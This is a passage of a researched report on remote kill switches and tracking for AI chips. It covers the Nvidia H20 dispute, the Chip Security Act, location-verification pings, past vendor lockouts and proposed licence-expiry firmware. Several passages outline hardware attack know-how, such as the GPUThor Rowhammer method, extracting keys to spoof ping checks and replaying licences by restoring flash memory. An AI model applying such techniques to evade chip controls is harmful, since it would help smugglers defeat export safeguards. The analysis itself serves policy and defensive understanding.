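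The Chinese regulator described no method, so nobody can repeat its finding. The ProASIC3 paper by Skorobogatov and Woods, by comparison, contained specific findings that Microsemi could dispute.

Another reader asked why the regulator had cited AI experts rather than computer security specialists. It may have relied on people who discuss chip controls as policy. American researchers and lawmakers had publicly proposed location checks, and the Senate bill ordered a study of ways to change how smuggled chips work. An official could have read those proposals as descriptions of existing products, or chosen to present them that way.

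CPO Magazine noted at the time that no public evidence supported the accusation. Later coverage of Nvidia and the tracking bill cites no independent examination of the H20 that confirmed the claim or ruled it out.

The claim about tracking is easier to test than the claim about shutdown. A chip that reports its location has to send a message, and the owner of a data centre can record all network traffic leaving the building. A shutdown function that nobody has used may send no messages, so investigators would have to find it in the chip or its firmware, which the trojan experiments showed to be difficult.

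Chinese companies had H20s, and China has laboratories that could take a chip apart or study its firmware. If they had found a kill switch, the government would have had a good reason to announce it, but also a reason to keep quiet, because announcing it would reveal to the Americans what China could detect. The lack of published proof is therefore only weak evidence against the accusation. China also had a commercial motive to accuse Nvidia, since the H20 competed with chips of similar capability from the Chinese company Huawei.

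Several of Schneier's readers doubted that a shutdown command could reach the chips, especially in a military data centre with no outside connection. One reader imagined a chip that shuts down when it receives particular training data and detects that it has a Chinese internet address, but pointed out that an owner could easily hide the address.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia mainly argues that a kill switch is a vulnerability the manufacturer adds on purpose. Attackers would look for it, and a switch built into the hardware would be a "permanent flaw beyond user control". Reber called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, so misuse of a switch could hurt people with no connection to AI exports. Foreign customers would also lose trust in American technology and could buy elsewhere.

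Reber cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency developed it to encrypt communications while letting American agencies read them. Few manufacturers adopted it. In 1994, a researcher showed that users could keep the encryption and lock the government out. A 16-bit check protected the part of the system that gave the government access, and because such a check has only 65,536 possible values, users could search for one that passed. The government ended the project in 1996.

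The Clipper story supports part of Nvidia's argument, because it shows that buyers may reject a product with a government backdoor and that an owner may find a way to defeat the backdoor. But the flaw CPO Magazine describes helped users escape surveillance rather than letting criminals spy on them.

CPO Magazine gives a better example of the danger from hackers. The security company RSA accepted $10 million to include an NSA-favoured component called Dual EC in some of its products. Malicious code discovered in firewalls in 2015 indicated that hackers, possibly backed by the Chinese government, had turned Dual EC into their own spying tool.

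Nvidia argues mostly against secret mechanisms. In its post, it opposes controls that work "without user knowledge and consent" and says there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. Supporters of openly declared controls can agree with both statements. A mechanism is not a backdoor by Zdziarski's tests if the buyer knows what it does and who operates it, and accepts it before the purchase. Outside specialists can also check a published design for mistakes before anyone relies on it.

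Reber compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake. Unlike a car buyer, someone who buys a chip under an export licence has already accepted limits on where it may go. The Senate bill's sponsors also expected buyers to benefit, because chips with security mechanisms would let the US relax its export rules and approve larger shipments to more countries. Later versions of the bill exempt chips that companies do not design or market for data centres, which would leave out many of the devices on Nvidia's list.

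Nvidia's objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Someone who stole the signing key for a declared switch could stop every chip that accepted that key, and publishing the design would not prevent this. Nvidia already guards keys of similar importance, because its GPUs accept firmware signed by the company. A built-in stop function would still make a stolen key easier to misuse, since the thief would not have to write malicious firmware and persuade owners to install it.

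### What a denial can establish

Nvidia's statement is unusually broad. It covers all the company's chips and lists backdoors, kill switches and spyware separately. Customers and investors could hold Nvidia to this statement if someone later found a deliberate switch, so the company has a strong reason not to lie. The denial is therefore stronger evidence than a refusal to comment would be.

Outsiders cannot check Nvidia's denial against the chip's design because the company does not publish its circuits or most of its firmware. A company hiding a kill switch would also deny having one, and an honest company might not know about a function that a supplier or factory had added.

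Nvidia's denial, like Microsemi's about the ProASIC3, depends on what its words mean. Nvidia's post gives no technical definition of a kill switch. An engineer might not consider a debugging command that can halt a GPU to be one, but a Chinese official might. The denial also describes Nvidia's current products and intentions, so it cannot rule out a later firmware update that adds a kill switch.

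A government could order a company to add a switch and forbid it to tell anyone. CPO Magazine mentions that the British government secretly demanded access to Apple's encrypted cloud storage in 2025. Apple refused and withdrew the encryption feature in the UK instead. Secret demands therefore do happen, but a large company can resist one, and it may become public.

Nvidia could give stronger evidence by letting outside auditors examine its source code and firmware, though even that would not rule out a hidden function.

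### Flaws that nobody planted

A chip with no backdoor can still have a flaw that lets an attacker stop it. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at the University of Toronto disclosed in August 2026. The attack uses Rowhammer, a physical weakness of computer memory. Memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells, and rapidly reading one row many times can change a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, in the next row.

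The memory has a defence that refreshes rows that seem to be under attack. GPUThor diverts this defence by reading several decoy rows while reading the row beside its target much more often. The researchers attacked four sections of memory for 24 hours each on four Nvidia workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With error correction turned off, they changed between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, whereas their earlier attack, GPUHammer, had changed 16.

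Nvidia had recommended error correction as protection against GPUHammer. The correction on these cards repairs one wrong bit in a small block of data and detects two, but three can cause a wrong repair. With error correction on, a day of hammering one section of an A6000's memory caused 11 errors that the card detected but could not repair, or about one every two hours. Each error stopped all programs running on the card and left it unusable until a reset. The researchers also used changed bits to gain administrator rights on the computer containing the A6000.

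GPUThor therefore disables a GPU, but it would make a poor kill switch because the attacker has to run a program on each card, wait for an error and repeat the process after every reset. The program needs no special privileges, so, as with the RISC-V halts, the risk is greatest where several customers share the hardware. An attacker with administrator rights could do more, but would still have to take over the machines one by one.

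The four cards also use GDDR6 memory, while the H20 and Nvidia's other large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory, which has a different structure. The results therefore do not show that GPUThor would work on a fleet of AI processors.

GPUThor works without anything having been planted in the chip. The attack has no secret key that restricts it to one party, and its effects depend partly on chance. A designer who wanted a kill switch would make it respond reliably and only to the right person. To protect against the attack, the Toronto team advised owners to watch the error counters, restrict untrusted programs and avoid sharing GPUs between customers.

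In *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN in October on other 2026 research, which found that attackers can tamper with the hardware beneath major AI models to make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. The hardware must still be running for a chatbot to answer, so this attack sabotages the output rather than shutting down the chips. That could be worse for the owner than a shutdown, because wrong answers may go unnoticed. The research is not evidence that anyone can disable a fleet of chips.

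### What the bill requires

Lawmakers rewrote the Chip Security Act several times. An early revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dates from 15 July 2025, about two weeks before the Chinese accusation. In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a longer version to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The three texts treat remote disabling differently:

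| Version | Deadline for the first checks | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | 180 days after the bill becomes law | Orders a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips |
| House draft, July 2025 | One year | Appears to delete that study and adds a clause about kill switches |
| House amendment, June 2026 | One year | Keeps the clause about kill switches |

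None of these texts requires remote disabling, but the original bill came closest. If the study had identified a suitable way to change how smuggled chips work, the Commerce Department would have had to require it in exported chips within two years. The department could also have chosen mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective it considered appropriate. A foreign buyer could reasonably see this as a possible route to a kill switch in future chips, but it is not evidence of what was inside the H20.

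Under the added clause, nobody may interpret the law as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that could limit what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop or restrict a chip outside a permitted area. The clause does not ban Commerce from requiring such mechanisms, and a neighbouring clause preserves the department's other powers over exports. The June amendment also directs Commerce to study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A future administration that wanted remote disabling could still try to require it, but would probably have to defend the requirement under another law.

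The June amendment applies to GPUs and similar data-centre products that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Ordinary central processors, network switches and chips inside the United States are exempt. Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finalise them. It could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and meeting other conditions.

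Some of the bill's wording became weaker between March and June 2026. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required checks "to the maximum extent practicable" and rules that included a duty to report chips whose location the checks could not confirm. Under the June version, the checks only had to be consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, and the rules "may" include the duty to report. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects to the deadlines. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and improved ones could take about four years.

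### Inspections, attestations and delay checks

Commerce could choose among several kinds of checks and vary them by region and company. The simplest is an inspection, in which someone visits the approved site, counts the chips and matches their serial numbers. This works even if the servers have no network connection, but the count is only accurate for that day. Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits and does not require surprise visits, so an owner who knew the date could bring chips back beforehand.

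An attestation is a formal statement that all the chips are accounted for. Under the June amendment, it would come from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. An American company would also have to certify that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Attestation suits a large cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. It costs less than sending inspectors but depends on the signer's honesty and record-keeping.

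The bill calls the technical option "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server, a computer whose own location is known. In one possible design, the server sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU signs the nonce with a private key stored on the chip and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km of the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. The chip is probably much closer, because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km in a millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the GPU takes time to sign the reply. Each millisecond of such delay adds 150 km to the radius in which the chip could be.

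A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. But a slow reply, such as one that takes 40 milliseconds, could come from a chip 6,000 km away or from a nearby chip on a slow network.

Suppose a company in Singapore secretly moves its GPUs to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, and leaves a computer behind to answer the server. That computer doesn't have the GPU's key, so it has to forward each nonce to Shanghai and wait for the signature. The round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds, which exposes the move if the server expects an answer within 2 milliseconds. If the company could extract the key, as Skorobogatov and Woods did with a key from the ProASIC3, it could copy it to the computer in Singapore and avoid detection.

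A chip's distance from one server may not be enough to show which country it is in. A 300 km circle around Singapore does not reach China, but one around Hanoi does. With several servers, an investigator can look for the area where the circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. To reach that accuracy with one server, the operator would have to know all the other delays to within about 0.2 milliseconds.

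A chip without a network connection cannot reply to the ping check. Under the bill, an unconfirmed location could lead to a report and an investigation, but the chip would keep working. One design for AI chips that stop when a licence expires ties the licence to location, so a missing reply would disable the chip. Of the five requirements for remote disabling, the ping check provides reach, because it needs a working connection, and recognition, because it identifies each chip by its key, but it does not disable the chip.

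### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies and has Nvidia as a member, opposed the bill. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

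Foster gave a different account in November. He said that Nvidia representatives who discussed the technical details with him responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request to confirm it. Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in presenting it as practical, so his account needs independent support. Both statements could also be true. Nvidia may be able to make its GPUs answer a ping, but nobody has tested whether the system would withstand years of attacks by smugglers.

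Nvidia's own software partly supports Foster's account. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor the condition and performance of their GPUs across several data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

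On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the US, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are newer companies that buy large numbers of GPUs and rent out the computing power. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites. A new head of compliance will report to Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

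In its announcement, Nvidia gave no start date and did not say whether neoclouds must install the tool on GPUs they already own, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) points out. The article also warns readers not to mistake Fleet Intelligence for a built-in GPS locator or a remote shutdown system, a distinction that matters after the H20 dispute. Software that reports a chip's condition sends information out. To disable the chip, it would also have to accept a command and act on it, and the coverage describes no such function.

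In the 2025 blog post, Reber defended software tools that work with the user's knowledge and consent, and contrasted "optional" features with hardware backdoors. Fleet Intelligence is still openly declared software, but it will no longer be optional for neoclouds outside the US. Nvidia thus now accepts compulsory tracking for some customers, though this doesn't contradict its denial that it had built a kill switch.

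Compulsory tracking will mainly affect companies that want to keep a good relationship with Nvidia, because a smuggler can leave the software off and disconnect the servers. Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware estimate that the equivalent of up to 1.5 million restricted GPUs has reached China, about 15 times the number that Fleet Intelligence covers. The tool could still help if some GPUs leave their approved sites through neoclouds, because Nvidia would notice when chips disappeared from a data centre, although it could not find them afterwards.

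### The bill's progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote and support from both parties. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

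In May, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten full-time employees. Ten people could write rules, process licences and prepare reports, but could not regularly inspect data centres around the world. The companies would therefore have to do most of the checking.

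The Chip Security Act reached the final stage as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report of 3 December that Scott had signalled support for the first time. The same day, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

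The defence bill includes two other chip bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similar chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chip-making machines. Its full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act is a separate proposal.

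On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed for the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the text includes all three chip bills and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Citing the South China Morning Post, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the text would go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers.

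The Chip Security Act was not yet law as of 9 December 2026, and the negotiators may have changed the June wording. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate.

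## Vendor limits on machines and chips already sold

Nvidia's tracking tool only reports on GPUs, but some manufacturers can restrict products after selling them. In 2022, someone reportedly locked farm machines that Russian soldiers had taken from Ukraine. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely shut down its chipmaking machines in Taiwan. Nvidia once halved the speed at which a graphics card could mine cryptocurrency, and Intel sold server processors with functions that worked only with a licence.

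| Product | Who holds control | How the restriction reaches it | What stops | Was the owner told? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere farm machines | Deere and its dealers | Probably a wireless data link | The machine will not start | Yes, Deere advertises remote access | Reportedly used |
| ASML's most advanced machines | ASML | Remote servicing, or the withholding of parts | The whole machine | The main customer apparently knows | Reported only as possible |
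| Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics card | Nvidia | Built into the card and its driver | Half the mining speed | Yes, before the sale | Used |
| Intel Xeon server processors | Intel and server makers | The owner installs a licence | Extra functions stay off without it | Yes | Used, then apparently abandoned |

### Farm machines taken from Ukraine

Russian forces occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022. Over several weeks, soldiers emptied a John Deere dealership there, according to a CNN report that CTV News published as *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and sent some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The machines had GPS, which tracked them as far as the village of Zakhan Yurt. The thieves could not start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

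CNN's account of the lock came from one contact in Melitopol, whom it did not name for safety reasons. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) adds some support. It reports that the dealer posted about the thefts on Facebook, and that Väderstad, the Swedish manufacturer of some of the stolen equipment, commented that the machines had been remotely locked. The Drive pointed out that no report identified who had sent the command, and Deere had not answered its questions. Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, wrote that the lock affected only some of the equipment. There is therefore fairly good evidence that somebody locked machines, but weaker evidence of how they did it and how many machines they stopped.

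Such a command could use JDLink, John Deere's data link to its machines. Deere tells customers that dealers can reprogram a machine and send it updates over this link. The larger tractors that Deere sells in the UK and Ireland have JDLink as standard, according to Farmer's Weekly's *John Deere's digital security*, along with an immobiliser that prevents the engine from starting without the right key.

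*Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) attributes the shutdown to VIN-locking, which lets only authorised technicians enter the codes needed to work on a machine's internal network. Deere has not confirmed this, and it can be only part of the explanation, because VIN-locking would make a lock hard to remove but could not have sent the stop command to Chechnya. The command presumably went over the data link, in which case a thief could have blocked it by disconnecting the antenna early enough.

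The thieves also had plenty of time to work on the lock. CNN's contact said they seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it, and that they could sell the harvesters for parts in any case. It is unclear from the coverage that May whether the consultants succeeded. They may have been able to use pirated Deere software from Ukraine, which American farmers had already been buying to repair their own tractors.

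Those farmers needed pirated software because Deere gave its full electronic repair tools only to its dealers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several states sued Deere over this in January 2025 and filed a settlement in July 2026. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), owners and independent repairers in the US get the means to disable and reset electronic locks and immobilisers for repairs. By the end of 2026, they should also be able to reprogram machines without a network connection. Deere did not admit breaking the law, but agreed to follow the order while the order awaited the judge's approval.

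The settlement also covers engines that automatically lose power or shut down after certain faults in the emission controls. The FTC says farmers will now be able to restart them without a dealer. The new tools still check that a user has permission to work on a particular machine, which should stop ordinary thieves. But Deere's locks worked partly because few people had the tools to remove them, and the order will give many more people access to those tools.

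The theft also started an argument about what criminals could do with the same controls. The writer Cory Doctorow said Deere's security was so poor that even moderately skilled hackers might gain access to its remote lock. John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, thought attackers would first have to break into a large manufacturer and then still go from farm to farm. He considered the ability to track and disable stolen equipment a benefit overall. A ransomware attack had halted production at the tractor maker AGCO that same month, so a break-in at a manufacturer is plausible, but sending valid commands to thousands of tractors is much harder than halting a factory.

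### ASML's machines in Taiwan

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the smallest circuits on the most advanced chips. Its biggest customer for them is TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other companies. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (May 2024) reported that both companies had ways to disable the machines, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials it could do so remotely.

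The full report, which TechCentral republished, relies on anonymous sources. They said ASML could force a shutdown through the remote access it uses for servicing and updates. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN the previous September that a military invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable". He could have been referring to their need for foreign supplies as much as to a shutdown switch. Nobody has reported that ASML ever used the shutdown on a customer.

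The claim is still more credible than the rumours about Syria's radars. Its sources described a specific conversation between a manufacturer and its government, and the alleged method fits how the machines work. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, costs more than €200 million and needs constant maintenance. According to the same sources, it soon stops working without ASML's spare parts.

ASML would therefore have two ways to stop a machine. A remote command would act quickly, but an invader who expected it could cut the connection first. Withholding parts and engineers would take longer but would work without a connection. Some customers, including TSMC, have contracts under which their own engineers do part of the routine maintenance, so an invader could keep the machines running for a while if those engineers cooperated. How long they ran would also depend on how many parts TSMC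 had in stock.

American lawmakers want to use the slower method against China. The MATCH Act would bar ASML from selling or servicing certain machines there, which puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Netherlands already bans sales of EUV machines to China, so the dispute is about older deep ultraviolet models. A servicing ban would need no hidden function in the machines, because Chinese factories would gradually lose the ability to repair the equipment they already have.

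ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, as Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. ASML has an interest in making this argument, since it expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China. But the argument is reasonable, because a customer who expects to lose a supplier has a strong reason to find another, and each use of the threat makes later uses less effective.

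The United States also cannot withdraw ASML's engineers by itself. The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act, a US bill, in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 9 December, ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was going to Washington to lobby against it.

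### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not get them. Mining then meant doing huge amounts of repetitive calculation in return for new coins, and graphics cards were good at it. Nvidia announced that its new card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at only half the speed it was capable of. It did this "very publicly" (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*), so buyers knew about the limit.

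The limiter responded to the mining calculations themselves, so Nvidia did not have to send the card a command, and the limiter would have worked just as well on a computer with no internet connection. But mining is harder to recognize than a signed command. A chip can check a digital signature exactly, while a limiter of this kind has to distinguish mining from games and other legitimate work, and miners can change their programs to look different.

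Nvidia expected owners to try to remove the limit. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* describes the protection as a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Nvidia also said owners could not bypass it by returning to an older driver.

Within weeks of the launch, Nvidia released a test version of its driver, number 470.05, that removed the limit. Owners only had to install it. Nvidia's Bryan Del Rizzo told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which lifted the limit in some configurations (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). Nvidia withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

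Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* contrasted the mistake with the company's earlier claims that several layers of security would make the limiter unhackable. Those layers were meant to reject software that Nvidia had not approved, so they could not stop Nvidia's own driver. Nvidia's engineers needed a way to run the card at full speed, much as Actel's needed a way into the ProASIC3. Once such a method becomes public, the manufacturer cannot take it back from owners who refuse later updates. The driver doubled a card's mining output at no cost to the miner.

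Nvidia extended the limit to other models in May 2021, using new versions of the chips that the leaked driver did not unlock. Developers of mining software recovered much of the lost speed within months and all of it by May 2022. That September, Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining, and Nvidia soon dropped the limit from its drivers. The newer limit therefore worked at least partly for about 12 of the last 16 months of Ethereum mining.

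Nvidia only wanted to make the cards less attractive to miners, and even a partial limit could do that. A government trying to stop a smuggled AI processor would need a restriction that held completely, against owners with far more at stake, since one data-centre GPU costs many times as much as a gaming card. But a limiter that only had to check a licence would not have to guess what the owner was calculating, which would remove one way to get around it.

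### Intel's licences for processor functions

Intel On Demand let customers pay to turn on processor functions that were off at first. Intel offered it on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and charged either for a one-time activation or based on use. According to Thomas-Krenn's *Intel On Demand*, the functions included circuits that speed up analyzing and moving data, and Software Guard Extensions, a security feature that protects parts of a program's memory.

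Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand*, a manual for server owners, explains that the basic processor worked from the start. To add a function, the owner installed a certificate for authentication and a licence for that function. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs* reported that each licence applied to the processor in one socket, not to the whole server or data centre. Some models could not gain certain functions because they lacked the circuits.

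Intel did not need to get past the owner's firewall, because the owner wanted the licence and would install it. An administrator could presumably carry a one-time licence into a closed hall on a disk. Charging by use would be harder there, because someone would have to report the use to Intel.

This is the closest of the four cases to a licensing system for AI processors, and it went on sale in ordinary commercial chips. It was not a kill switch, because a processor without a licence still did its main job and a one-time activation never expired. To control the whole chip, a vendor would have to license something the chip cannot work without and make the licence expire, as some designs for AI chips propose.

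Intel seems to have given up on the scheme. It archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware. The later Xeon 6 processors do not have it. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* suggests that Intel probably dropped it because it was unpopular, and mentions an earlier paid upgrade for the Pentium G6950.

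If that is right, the difficulty was commercial rather than technical, because buyers dislike paying again for something already inside a chip they own. Ending the scheme would have been more disruptive if the licences had needed renewal. Existing customers lose little when a vendor stops supporting a one-time activation, but a chip that needs new permission every month would stop working unless someone else took over issuing it.

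### Why an AI chip is harder to stop

A stolen harvester works outdoors, where it can receive a signal, and an EUV machine needs parts that only one company supplies. An AI processor can run in a closed hall without an outside signal or parts from a sole supplier. Nvidia doesn't routinely service it, and it will go on running the software it already has. The owner can buy the electricity and cooling it needs from other companies.

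ASML also has far fewer products to track than Nvidia. By May 2024, it had shipped just over 200 EUV machines, each the size of a bus and therefore hard to hide or smuggle. Nvidia has no similar overview of the GPUs smuggled into China.

Nvidia could refuse to replace broken GPUs, but this would reduce a data centre's capacity only slowly, whereas one missing part can stop an entire EUV machine. Suppose an owner has 1,000 GPUs and 5 per cent of the working ones fail each year. With no replacements, about 857 would still work after three years (1,000 × 0.95^3). The owner could spread the work over those and use parts from the broken servers to repair others.

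Losing software updates would matter more over time. New AI models may need features that old drivers lack, and flaws in the old drivers would stay unrepaired. An owner who mainly wants to keep running existing models could put up with this for years. The H20 dispute gives Chinese buyers another reason to keep their GPUs isolated and refuse updates, whether or not the accusation was true.

Dependence on the vendor, like compulsory tracking, mainly constrains customers who expect to buy again. To control a smuggler's chips in a similar way, Nvidia would have to design them to depend on the company before selling them. The smuggler would then have the same reason to break that dependence that miners had in 2021.

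## AI chips that stop when a licence expires

A GPU that Nvidia sells today will run for as long as its owner can power and cool it. Several designers have proposed AI chips that would stop after a limited time unless they received a new licence. Each licence would be a digitally signed message that allows one chip to do a fixed amount of work. Whoever issues the licences could stop a chip by not issuing the next one. This mechanism is a deadman's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

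Designers prefer expiring licences to an "off" command because the command might not reach the chip. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives the example of chips in unknown places that their owners have shielded from signals and kept off the internet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a connected chip receives only what its owner lets through, so the owner could block a stop message. It concludes that withholding a licence is the only reliable remote off-switch.

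With a licence, the owner rather than the regulator has to get each message to the chip, so the regulator does not need to know where the chip is. A smuggler would have to apply for permission to use smuggled chips or find a way around the check. Most of the engineering therefore goes into making the check hard to bypass.

### Licences checked by firmware

The simplest designs use security features that some GPUs already have. In 2024, the American research organisation RAND described a scheme called "offline licensing". A GPU with an expired licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance, according to Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that speed, 10,000 GPUs would do the work of 100, and a 30-day training run would take more than eight years. The owner could still start the machine and diagnose the problem. Intel On Demand already used licences to control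 processors, but only their extra functions.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a stricter version in which an unlicensed chip does no computing at all. The manufacturer could deliver it as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that specifies its licence number, which chip it is for and how many clock cycles that chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a private key. Petrie's example allows 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in 7.7 days.

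Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they come closest to measuring how long a chip has been in use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists alternatives, including energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Counting several of these at once would make tampering harder, because the readings would have to be consistent with one another.

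A chip with this firmware would start with secure boot, in which permanent code checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. Without that check, the owner could load firmware that ignores licences. The firmware then looks in the chip's permanent memory for an unused licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any licence the chip has already used, and carries the regulator's signature. If so, it records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip run. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it reports an error and does no more work.

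An owner might also try to install older firmware that the manufacturer signed before licensing existed. Chips can block this with a counter that only goes up and sets the oldest version they will accept. The manufacturer can raise the counter on new chips before they leave the factory, but on a chip already sold the owner has to do it. The regulator could ask for proof that the counter was raised through an attestation, a report on the chip's state that the chip signs with its own key. Flaws in later versions are harder to deal with. If one version lets owners skip the licence check, an owner who has not raised the counter past that version can keep using it indefinitely.

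The chip also needs a way to reject licences it has already used. If it records them in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory before using a licence, restore it afterwards and use the licence again. One-time fuses would prevent this, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 spare fuses and one licence per fuse, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and accept only a licence that contains it. This method needs no permanent record, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

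Nvidia's public documentation suggests that its H100 GPU has the necessary secure boot and protection against reverting to old firmware, though it does not include how much secure memory is free. Petrie estimated in April 2024 that engineers could build a first version in about three months and a more robust one in six.

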